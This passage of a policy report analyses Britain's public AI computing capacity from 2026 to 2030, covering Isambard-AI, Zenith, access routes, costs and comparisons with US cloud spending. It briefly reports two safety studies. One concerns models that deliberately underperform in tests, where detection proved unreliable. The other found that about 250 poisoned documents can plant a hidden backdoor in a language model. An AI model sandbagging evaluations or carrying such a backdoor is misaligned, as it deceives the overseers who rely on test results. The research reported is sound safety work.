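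The largest safeguard is the £250 million for specialised hardware that the government has kept back for phase 2. This is 63% of its planned spending on such chips, and none of the three companies has a published right to any of it. The government can use the money to buy more of a design that works well, or to buy from another supplier if none of the three does.

How much officials will know when they order phase 2 depends on its opening date. If manufacture takes a year and installation six months, they would have to order by about September 2028 for phase 2 to open at the end of March 2030. That would give them roughly half a year of experience with phase 1, if it opens on time. For an opening in April 2029, the start of the planned period, they would have to order in autumn 2027, when the only results would come from the lab and perhaps from Durham.

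## 2026 to 2030: what British researchers can use, and for what

Until phase 1 of the new supercomputer opens, British researchers will depend mainly on Isambard-AI at Bristol and Zenith at Cambridge. Dawn no longer seems to be offered. The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page still listed it beside Zenith in July 2026, but HTN, a health technology news site, reported that Zenith replaces it. By November the government was offering only Isambard-AI and Zenith on its *AI Research Resource* page.

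### Capacity year by year

UKRI awards time in GPU-hours, each equal to one GPU running for an hour. The table gives annual rates in millions of GPU-hours, converted to the equivalent on Isambard-AI's GPUs. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so it can supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year, and less after maintenance.

| Millions of GPU-hours a year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
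| Isambard-AI | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 (five years old in July) |
| Dawn | Up to 9, then replaced | – | – | – | – |
| Zenith (estimate) | 12–16, from August | 12–16 | 12–16 | 12–16 | 12–16 |
| AIRR Cloud (planned; estimate) | Pilot of about 3, firms only | Up to 26 | Up to 26 | Up to 26 | Contract ends in March |
| New supercomputer (planned; estimate) | – | – | Up to 160 | Up to 160, or 200–550 once phase 2 opens | 200–550 |

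Zenith's size is the least certain of the existing figures, because Cambridge has not published a chip count. The government's £36 million would buy 670 to 920 accelerators at the prices of the first AIRR machines. Each of Zenith's accelerators reads its memory about twice as fast as one of Bristol's, so it counts as two in the table. The makers' claim of six times Dawn's performance would give a much higher number. But AIRR users may not get the whole machine, because the University of Cambridge says a second UKRI programme, the National Compute Resource, also paid for it.

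The figures for the new supercomputer convert the earlier estimates of its speed in AI exaflops.

AIRR Cloud, a planned expansion worth £250 million including VAT, would give AIRR users time on a commercial provider's machines. Find a Tender lists estimated contract dates of May 2026 to March 2030. DSIT wanted a single supplier to manage the service, with a core of reserved capacity and the option to add more. In July 2026, two months after the estimated start, DSIT still described AIRR Cloud as a future addition, and the government does not appear to have announced a supplier since. At an illustrative £2.50 per GPU-hour, the £208 million left after VAT would buy 83 million hours, or about 26 million a year if the service opened in January 2027.

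In a small initial pilot under the *Cloud access call* (2026), small and medium-sized firms had one week in July to apply for up to £400,000 of cloud credit each. University researchers could not apply. The government planned to make about 20 awards and to hold a ballot if too many firms applied.

Computing capacity will probably be scarcest in 2027. No new publicly owned AIRR machine is due that year, so any growth has to come from a cloud service that is already late.

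Isambard-AI will reach the usual replacement age of about five years in July 2030, and Zenith in the summer of 2031. If phase 2 opens at the end of March 2030, the last date in the plan, it will overlap with Isambard-AI's normal working life by only four months. If it opens a year late, as Isambard-AI did, Bristol will have to keep an ageing machine running or AIRR will have to do without it. Old machines can run for longer, but they fail more often and use more electricity for each calculation than newer chips would.

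### How researchers get time

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* sets out the three routes to computing time open to most applicants. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI Fund have a fourth.

| Route | Who can use it | GPU-hours | Period | GPUs this would keep busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and elsewhere | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to 5 |
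| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to 9 |
| AI Open Access | Anyone working in a priority field | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups chosen by the fund | Up to 1 million | Not published | – |

Gateway is for beginners and for people testing their code before they apply for more computing time. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists it as open to users of both machines. UKRI accepts Gateway and Rapid Access applications at any time, and the Bristol centre says it awards access promptly.

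The large awards come in rounds, so a group that misses a deadline has to wait for the next one. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, enough for 160 of the smallest awards or fewer than six of the largest. Applications closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start 38 days later, on 24 August.

Applicants in this call had to review up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who missed the reviewing deadline lost their own application. UKRI drew each proposal's reviewers from a different pool, so reviewers could not help their own applications by marking others down. UKRI sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier got hours first, with a partly random draw if there were not enough. Another draw could decide which middle-tier projects got the remaining hours. UKRI and the business department made the final allocation.

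A draw is a sensible way to decide quickly when many good proposals are hard to rank. But it makes planning difficult, because a strong team can lose and have no machine for its next year's work.

UKRI sets usage quotas over the life of each project that wins computing time, and can pause a project to make room for urgent national work. Academic projects need a leader at lecturer level or above, so doctoral students and junior researchers have to find a senior colleague to apply.

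Companies that use AIRR have to cover part of their project's cost themselves. The value of the computing time can make up at most 70% of the cost of a small firm's feasibility study, and at most 35% of the cost of a medium-sized firm's product development. A small firm that receives £70,000 worth of computing time for a feasibility study therefore has to spend at least £30,000 of its own money on the project.

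### Demand, and who has time set aside

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Every call for access was oversubscribed. The university does not appear to have published the number of applications or the total hours used, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

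By contrast, Salmon reports that the government's evaluation of AIRR counted 414 projects from 43 universities and found enough capacity to meet demand in the period it covered, though there were signs of strain by the end. Both accounts can be right, because each call has its own allocation of hours, and applicants can be turned away while the machine still has room. The 8 million hours in the 2026 call are only about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

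Some of the rest is already reserved. The University of Bristol keeps around 5% of the machine for its own research, TechInformed reported, or about 2.4 million hours a year. The government does not seem to have published a share for Sovereign AI or the AI Security Institute.

The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* named six start-ups that would receive Sovereign AI awards of up to a million hours of computing time each. If all six got the maximum, they would use an eighth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, three quarters as much as the whole open call. The evaluation singled out these allocations as a reason for the growing strain.

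The AI Security Institute has used Isambard-AI since its earliest trials, for work ranging from daily coding to large training runs, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026). A government safety body has a good case for guaranteed time, but because the shares of computing time aren't published, universities can't tell how much they are competing for.

Forecasts of future demand are less reliable. Salmon reports that the consultants Technopolis put Britain's current demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, enough to keep about four million GPUs running continuously, and expect it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of demand. Even at the lower figure, that is about 5 billion hours a year, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply, so either the two estimates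 cover different things or one of them is wrong. The forecast growth of about thirtyfold may be more useful than the totals, and it is faster than the twentyfold expansion planned for AIRR.

### What people have done with Isambard-AI

Researchers on the FinText project, at the University of Manchester and University College London (UCL), tested whether a general-purpose forecasting model can predict financial markets without special training. They built more than 600 specialised models using data from 94 countries, and these predicted real outcomes better than general-purpose models did. The work used 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 per model, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Building so many models made the result more convincing, because a single model could have succeeded by chance.

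UK-LLM, led by Pontus Stenetorp at UCL, builds language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. It has used more than half a million GPU-hours. The team made at least one Welsh model by further training an existing NVIDIA model, although the University of Bristol describes the project's models as built from scratch. NVIDIA reports that this Welsh model is 87% accurate on Welsh tests and no worse in English, and Stenetorp says the project's latest release beats even large commercial models in Welsh. Starting from an existing model saves a great deal of computing time, but it also means that a "sovereign" model is built on an American company's work.

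Some useful projects need very little computing time. David Topping's team at Manchester retrained an NVIDIA weather model to map British air pollution at a resolution of 2 to 3 kilometres, compared with 50 kilometres in the original model. A calculation that used to take days now takes seconds or minutes. The retraining took two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, which is less than 4% of a full Gateway award.

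DSIT's example is Astronomical AI, a small company that used Isambard-AI to train and check models on three-dimensional CT scans. The models are meant to help diagnose lung cancer and plan radiotherapy. DSIT does not appear to have published the hours used or the models' accuracy, so for now this is evidence that a company could use the machine, but little evidence of any benefit to patients.

### What a month on a tenth of the machine buys

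A tenth of Isambard-AI is 545 GPUs. Over 30 days they provide about 392,000 GPU-hours, well within the limit for an Open Access award.

A well-run training job might sustain a tenth of the advertised peak, or 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU. Over the month, the group would get about 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. An old rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter, which would let the group train a model of about 68 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers now usually train smaller models on much more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards. With 15 trillion tokens, the group could train a model of only about 6 billion parameters. Training LLaMA-3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and also used about 15 trillion tokens, would take the same 545 GPUs more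 than eleven months.

The group would be unlikely to get all its GPU hours in a single month. UKRI's quotas may stop it from using 545 GPUs at once, and the same award spread evenly over six months would provide only about 90 GPUs at a time. The group would also need to use some of its hours for trial runs, since a mistake in the final run could waste the whole award.

The same arithmetic can be used to check claims. The start-up Prima Mente, which is developing a blood test for dementia, received a million GPU-hours through Sovereign AI. The University of Bristol says the company's Pleiades 2 model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 80 trillion tokens. If every parameter were used for every token, the training would need 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A million GPU-hours supply less than a third of that even at the advertised peak speed, and about 3% at a realistic speed. The model may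 use only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do, or the company may also have had other computers.

### What the new supercomputer should add

DSIT wants researchers to train, test and deploy models on the new supercomputer, and it expects large-scale inference and AI agents to be among the main uses.

Isambard-AI can already do inference in bulk. At the 720 tokens a second calculated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model with 16 users per chip, the 392,000-hour award would produce about a trillion tokens, enough for 20 million agent tasks of 50,000 tokens each. This estimate leaves out the time spent reading prompts, and agents with long working records would produce far fewer tokens. Even so, token volume is not the main problem for research on mid-sized models.

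Speed is a bigger constraint. Each task takes 14 minutes on one of Bristol's chips, so a hundred experiments that each depend on the last take almost a day, however many other chips are free. Chips with much faster memory could cut this to a few hours, and researchers could then change direction the same day.

Testing also takes a lot of inference. Yali Du, at King's College London, studies how hundreds of AI agents behave when individual and common interests conflict. She found that newer models can produce worse results for the group than older ones when each agent acts in its own interest. The AI Security Institute tried ten methods of detecting models that deliberately do badly in tests, and concluded that current methods may not be reliable. Studies like these must run the same models repeatedly under different conditions, so cheaper inference would let researchers test more models more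 thoroughly.

Deployment would be the largest change, because all of AIRR's current awards suit experiments with an end date. King's College London is developing a system that explains its reasoning to the pathologists who check for cancer. British hospital trusts produce roughly two million pathology images a year, or one every 16 seconds. A modest number of GPUs might keep up, but hospitals would need them every day for years, and UKRI can currently pause any project. The new supercomputer's hardware will be suitable for deployment, but it will come under the same AIRR rules, which will be unsuitable unless the government adds longer awards with guaranteed service. Bristol is preparing its own inference services, which could show well before 2028 what guaranteed long-term service requires.

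### Which research can go ahead now

The existing machines work well for projects of up to a few hundred thousand GPU-hours, such as adapting a language model, training specialised models for science or medicine, and comparing many small models. Safety research is often small enough too. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI in a study that found around 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in a language model, almost regardless of its size. AIRR also lets medical researchers train models on NHS data without sending it abroad.

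Groups that want to train large general-purpose models will have to scale down their plans. At the realistic speed used above, training LLaMA-3 70B would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours, more than half of the 2026 call's budget. The largest open award is 1.4 million. British academics can study how such models learn by training smaller ones, but some abilities and faults may appear only at full size.

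Researchers who need very fast agents, a service that runs without interruption, or a way to move work between several new kinds of chip will mostly have to wait for phase 1. Those who need high-precision simulation will instead have to wait for the Edinburgh machine in early 2028.

Other researchers may have to go elsewhere because of their subject. The 2026 Open Access call favoured medicine, materials, fusion, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. That last category is broad enough to include some researchers from other fields, but a historian with a large archive to analyse could struggle to qualify, and a Gateway award is limited to 10,000 hours. Technopolis found that references to AI grew faster in the arts and humanities than in any other field, by more than 200% in five years, though probably from a low base.

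University and regional machines can take some of this work. Almost half of the computer users Technopolis surveyed rely on local or private clusters. But these are also under pressure. Bede, a machine shared by universities in northern England, lost its funding in July 2026, and six of its eight members agreed to keep it running for another year. According to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026), outside users no longer get an allocation. Bede's older GPUs still had spare capacity in August, but its Grace-Hopper chips, the type used in Isambard-AI, were oversubscribed.

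## 2026 to 2030: what the US cloud companies are building

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, about 200 times the new supercomputer's whole budget. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that this was 84% more than in the same months of 2025. Microsoft's quarterly figure in the table is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

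| Company | July to September 2026 | Guidance for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $220bn |
| Google | $51.4bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | About $45bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135–145bn |
| **Total** | **Over $210bn** | **$720–740bn** |

The same four companies spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). They have not yet given dollar figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending is likely to be $1 trillion that year.

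That may be too high, because the companies are running short of spare cash. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they invested more cash than their businesses produced. But the companies would find it difficult to stop suddenly, as Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

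Britain will take about four years to spend its £750 million. At $1.36 to the pound, that is about $1.02 billion, or 0.14% of the $730 billion midpoint of the four companies' 2026 guidance. The companies spend that much in about 12 hours. It would take them nine hours if their spending reached $1 trillion in 2027, and 22 if it fell back to the 2025 level. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion, for example, went on its cloud business. Even if AI accounted for only half of the total, the companies would spend the equivalent of the British budget on AI in a day.

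### The largest sites

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It gives their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit calculations. Each of Isambard-AI's GPUs counts as about one H100-equivalent.

The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites running in November 2026 with its five largest planned sites, both from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A dash means the site is outside the top five on that measure.

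| Site | Owner | Power now (MW) | H100-equivalents now | Planned power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,531 (2027) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 (2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | – |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | – |
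| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | – | – | 2,263 (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle, for OpenAI | – | – | 1,750 (2028) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | – | – | 1,632 (2028) |

Colossus 2 already uses about 40 times as much power as the new British supercomputer would at its full 30 megawatts, and Microsoft plans to use 75 times as much in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the true multiple for Colossus 2 is probably between 30 and 58. The difference may be larger, because Epoch AI counts only the computing equipment, while DSIT's 30 megawatts may also have to cover cooling and other overheads, which add another 20% to 50%.

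Slower growth would hardly change this comparison, because the ratio would stay at about 42 even if no company built a site bigger than today's largest.

The biggest sites may already be growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the largest site would pass 4,000 megawatts by mid-2028, nearly twice the planned size of Fairwater Wisconsin. But Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, and companies can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, so its list probably omits some of the largest sites of 2029 and 2030.

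OpenAI's Stargate programme, run with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, has about 7,000 megawatts of planned capacity and a target of 10,000, according to Quartz. Meta will lease data centres in Louisiana and Texas from 2028 and 2029, at an expected cost of $41 billion.

### Britain's share of world capacity

Estimating the new supercomputer's share of the world's AI capacity takes more assumptions. Its estimated speed is roughly four to eleven times Isambard-AI's, or that of 23,000 to 62,000 H100s. The calculations below use 40,000.

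Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. That means they added about 13 million in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the amount added has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, chip makers would add about 33 million that year, bringing the total to about 53 million.

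The world would then be adding the equivalent of Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs every hour and a half. At the end of 2026, Isambard-AI would have about 1/10,000 of world capacity, and the new supercomputer, if it already existed, would have about 1/1,300.

The supercomputer's share when it is due to be complete depends heavily on how much computing the cloud companies add before then. The table starts from 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and gives the position at the end of 2029, three months before the last planned opening date, assuming that nobody retires any chips. The final column also assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI, and that the four companies keep the same share of purchases.

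| Yearly growth in new capacity | World total, end of 2029 | New supercomputer's share | Four companies' spending in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 million | 1 part in 3,800 | $0.3 trillion |
| 1.5-fold | 291 million | 1 part in 7,300 | $1.1 trillion |
| 2-fold | 520 million | 1 part in 13,000 | $2.7 trillion |
| 2.5-fold (recent rate) | 866 million | 1 part in 22,000 | $5.2 trillion |

The recent rate is unlikely to last until 2030, because it would require the four companies to spend seven times as much in 2029 as in 2026. Epoch AI argues that computing capacity at the leading AI companies can't keep growing at its present pace for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A rate between 1.5-fold and 2-fold is more plausible. At that rate, the new supercomputer would have between 1/13,000 and 1/7,300 of world capacity. Isambard-AI has about the same share now, so the £750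 million would keep Britain roughly where it is.

The government's target of expanding AIRR twentyfold looks better on this measure. Twenty times Isambard-AI's capacity would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, or 1/7,900 of the world total even if that total keeps growing at its recent rate.

All these shares could be somewhat too low, because they are based on chips sold, and buyers take months to install chips. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If the same proportion held in later years, each share would be between a quarter and two thirds larger.

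### What the same money buys later

Waiting also lets Britain buy better chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site gives a rough starting price. Epoch AI put its cost at $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 (£37,000) each, including the buildings. At that price, £750 million would buy about 20,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Britain would probably pay more, because Amazon designs many of its own chips and buys in enormous quantities.

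The table shows how many H100-equivalents the same £750 million would buy in later years if the yearly improvement stayed at 30%, and if it fell to 15%.

| Year of purchase | 30% more computing per pound each year | 15% more each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2028 | 34,000 | 27,000 |
| 2029 | 45,000 | 31,000 |

A faster machine that opens later starts behind in total work. Suppose Britain could buy all the hardware in 2027 and open in early 2028, or buy it in 2029 and open in early 2030. If chips improved by 30% a year, the later machine would be about 1.7 times as fast and would catch up after nearly three years of operation, around the end of 2032. At 15% a year, it would need more than six years, which is past the usual replacement age. Waiting is therefore a reasonable way to get more total work in the long term only if chips keep improving quickly, and a doctoral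 student who finishes in 2029 would not be able to use the later machine during their degree.

Computing per watt matters as much as computing per pound at a site with a fixed power supply. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. The ratio of these growth rates suggests that computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the computing capacity possible at a 30-megawatt site would nearly triple in three years.

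This is only an average, and the two records often belong to different sites. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt before cooling. Isambard-AI, which is older, has at least 1,090 with cooling included, so Colossus 2 is no more efficient by this measure. Buying later therefore doesn't guarantee the new supercomputer's host the average gain.

The benefit of waiting may be greater for inference, which will take more than half of the new supercomputer's budget. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit speed, which leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips, grew 2.6-fold. This supports the government's decision to keep £250 million back for later inference chips, although one year of unusually fast progress does not establish a trend.

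### Memory prices

Rising memory prices could cancel part of these gains. Demand from AI companies is driving the increase, and the US cloud companies can reserve supplies years ahead in quantities that a British public body can't match.

Suppose memory makes up a quarter of the price of an AI server. If the price of memory doubled and nothing else changed, the server would cost 25% more, which would cancel nearly all of one year's 30% improvement. A chip with an unusually large memory would be affected more. Fractile's design may be affected less, because it builds memory into the processor and could need fewer separate memory chips.

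High memory prices may not last until the second purchase, because memory makers are likely to expand production and a slowdown in data-centre building would free up supply. Prices in 2028 are still uncertain, which is another reason to avoid buying everything at once.

### Why a 2030 machine need not have old chips

The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware* warned that commercial systems could overtake the supercomputer's specifications before it opens. Commercial systems are already larger than the planned machine. It is not yet clear whether its chips will be out of date, because DSIT did not fix a chip count or a speed in 2026 and the government has yet to order most of the hardware.

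If the government orders the phase 2 hardware in September 2028 and opens the machine in March 2030, it can choose from the chips on offer in 2028, regardless of when ministers announced the project. Buying everything in 2026 would have given researchers a machine sooner, but that machine would be close to replacement age by 2030.

Delaying the order for a supercomputer can improve the machine, as it may at Edinburgh, where an exaflop should now take far fewer GPUs. Once the chips are ordered, any delay in construction or testing means the machine opens with older chips. ARCHER2 lost 18 months this way. The risky period for the new supercomputer is therefore between buying the chips for each phase and opening that phase. The first such period has already begun, as £146.8 million of chips are under contract but no site has been named.

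The drawback of buying in phases is that the phase 1 chips will be two or three years old when phase 2 opens, and the operators will have to keep both generations working together. But researchers will have used the older chips in the meantime.

### Private data centres in Britain

Some of the American companies' money is going into data centres in Britain. Microsoft, Google, Oracle and NVIDIA all announced large plans for Britain in 2025, according to ITPro's *Can the UK achieve AI sovereignty?* Microsoft pledged £22 billion. Google pledged £5 billion, which includes a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London. NVIDIA planned to have 120,000 of its chips in Britain by the end of 2026, about 22 times as many as Isambard-AI has. There appears to be no public count of how many have arrived.

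The largest tangible part of Microsoft's plan was a supercomputer at Loughton, in Essex. The British company Nscale was to build the £2 billion data centre, and Microsoft was to use it for Azure, its cloud service. The site was to start with 50 megawatts and later expand to 90, and Nscale planned to deliver 23,040 NVIDIA GPUs in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). The new national supercomputer will probably have fewer accelerators and will open about three years after Loughton's planned date.

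In September 2026, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that Nscale's Loughton site might not have enough power until the next decade. In October, Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reported that the site's electricity connection, which Nscale had expected by the end of 2026, would not come until the 2030s, and that Microsoft had pulled out. Microsoft's withdrawal left Loughton without any publicly announced customer.

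Microsoft declined to comment on its reasons. Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*, attributed the withdrawal to concerns about the power supply. Nscale blames a grid problem affecting all of London. It says it remains committed to the site and is looking at other sources of power, possibly including generation at Loughton.

Nscale has agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion for projects abroad, although it lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026. If a company with that much business can't get 50 megawatts near London before the 2030s, the host of the new supercomputer should not expect to get 20 or 30 megawatts there quickly. Ofgem, the energy regulator, estimates that proposed data centres account for about 73,000 megawatts of demand in the connection queue. It has proposed a refundable fee to discourage speculative projects.

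Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has a smaller and perhaps more practical plan for 65 megawatts in Britain by 2027. That would still be more than twice the new supercomputer's full power, and it would come nearly three years earlier. AMD, which makes Zenith's accelerators, has also pledged to invest in Britain. The government's AI Growth Zones may help other companies build.

None of this gives British researchers free computing time. ITPro points out that much of the new equipment will be available only to the cloud companies' customers. A university can become a customer on the same terms as any business. The companies do not appear to have promised to reserve a share of their British sites for academics, and a Growth Zone's help with power and planning does not by itself create one.

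With a data centre in Essex rather than Texas, British users could keep sensitive data in the country, and large files would have less far to travel. But an American cloud company could still decide who used its chips and at what price, so a site in Britain provides only part of what ministers mean by sovereign compute.

### Who uses all this capacity

The comparisons above are between a machine for researchers and data centres used mostly for other work. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, and the other half is shared between its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and services such as recommendations. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world total, and in mid-2025 it used about half of its capacity to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

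Without the new supercomputer, a British chemist would still have access to very little of this computing capacity. For scientists, a fairer comparison would be with the time that academics in other countries can get on public machines, or with the computing that a research grant can rent. The number of users also matters, because Isambard-AI's GPUs serve around a thousand projects a year, while a company can use hundreds of thousands of chips for one model.

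The size of the private sites matters to researchers who want to study the most advanced models by building their own. OpenAI had access to about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The new supercomputer would have 40,000 in 2030, less than half of OpenAI's 2023 capacity, and hundreds of groups would share it. British academics will be able to examine and adapt models that companies release, but they won't be able to train rival models on this machine.

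Researchers also cannot assume that the companies will have spare capacity to sell. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. At $15 billion a year, the supercomputer's £750 million budget would last 25 days.

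## What the wait costs: building, renting or sharing

Most university AI researchers work with a handful of GPUs and have no money to rent more. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions around the world in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's computers could not run one job across several machines. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines.

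The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, so frustrated researchers may have been more likely to answer. But Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long models take to train on such hardware. Four NVIDIA A100 GPUs, a common type in universities, take 18 days to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, and 170 days to train the 6.9-billion-parameter version. Eight of the newer H100s would train the larger model in 32 days. That is about 6,100 GPU-hours, so even a Gateway award, AIRR's smallest kind, would be enough to make the experiment practical.

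Science also loses when researchers cannot check each other's results. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential 2021 model that links images with text. Researchers first credited much of its success to its training method, and about three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the method mattered less than they had thought.

### Does more computing power produce better research?

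*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose AI models and surveyed 229 lead authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Papers that used more computing power tended to receive more citations, but only about one in six papers stated how many GPUs it used. Among authors whose own accounts could be compared with their papers, 46% had used more GPUs than their papers reported.

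The link between computing power and citations looks weak in a larger study of AI language research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Among the papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the 20% with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the GPU capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Papers with ten times the GPU capability ranked about 3.5 percentiles higher for citations, after allowing for year, conference and topic.

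Neither study can measure the experiments that researchers gave up. A group that can't get enough GPUs may choose a question that needs less computing power and publish a good paper on it, and the data would not show that the shortage had affected its work. Even the small link that Chen and colleagues found may have other causes, since well-equipped groups often have more staff and better-known authors. Still, the results give reason to doubt that twenty times the computing power would bring anything like twenty times the scientific benefit.

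The gap between universities and companies is clearest in building large models. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from universities, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

British evidence is thinner. In a survey of 247 researchers and innovators for UKRI's *Shaping the Future of UK Large-scale Compute*, more than 40% named a lack of large-scale computing as their main concern. Respondents feared that researchers would simplify their projects or move abroad, but the survey did not measure how many had done either. UKRI acknowledges that the sample may not be representative. The survey ran after the 2023 compute review and probably before AIRR opened, so it cannot show how much Isambard-AI has helped.

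### The case for building

A state-owned machine can serve people who could not pay to use it. At an illustrative price of £2.50 per GPU-hour, a Gateway award is worth up to £25,000 and the largest open award is worth £3.5 million. Ministers can also reserve time for work with little commercial value, such as language models for Welsh.

Building also keeps skilled staff in the country. When UKRI asked what held researchers back apart from computing power, the most common answers were too little training, too few skilled workers and poor access to software services. A national centre employs people who can help a biologist move a program from a laptop to a thousand GPUs. A cloud company sells similar help, but its engineers have less reason to spend a month on an obscure scientific program.

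But public ownership doesn't guarantee fair access. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the leading US research universities made up about 71% of users of America's national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Groups that already have experienced staff tend to write better applications and have programs ready to run.

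Claims about the savings from public machines also need care. Hazell reports that Doubleword, a start-up, runs inference on Isambard-AI for 90% to 95% less than other leading providers charge. If that figure excludes most of what taxpayers paid for the machine, it reflects the value of free computing time to a company rather than Britain's cost of providing it.

The biggest drawback of building is the delay, since a machine that opens in 2028 or 2030 cannot meet a need for 500 GPUs in 2027.

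### The case for renting

Renting avoids the construction risk because the provider has already found the site, connected the power and tested the chips. A researcher can use a new generation of accelerators soon after it reaches the cloud and stop paying when the experiment ends. Some cloud providers also rent out specialised inference chips, so a group that wants to study very fast agents may not have to wait for phase 1.

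The main obstacle to renting is money, since 85% of academics have no cloud budget. Renting 545 GPUs, a tenth of Isambard-AI, for a month would cost about £980,000 at £2.50 per GPU-hour, which is more than the total value of many research grants. The government could pay through AIRR Cloud once that service has a supplier.

When a contract for rented computing time ends, the country keeps no building or power supply. Renting also adds to its dependence on foreign firms, which UKRI notes already provide most of British industry's cloud computing, hardware and commercial software.

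### When owning becomes cheaper

An owner pays for a GPU whether or not anyone uses it, while someone renting by the hour pays only for the hours used. Owning is therefore cheaper above a certain level of use:

*break-even use = total cost of owning ÷ (hours in the machine's life × rental price)*

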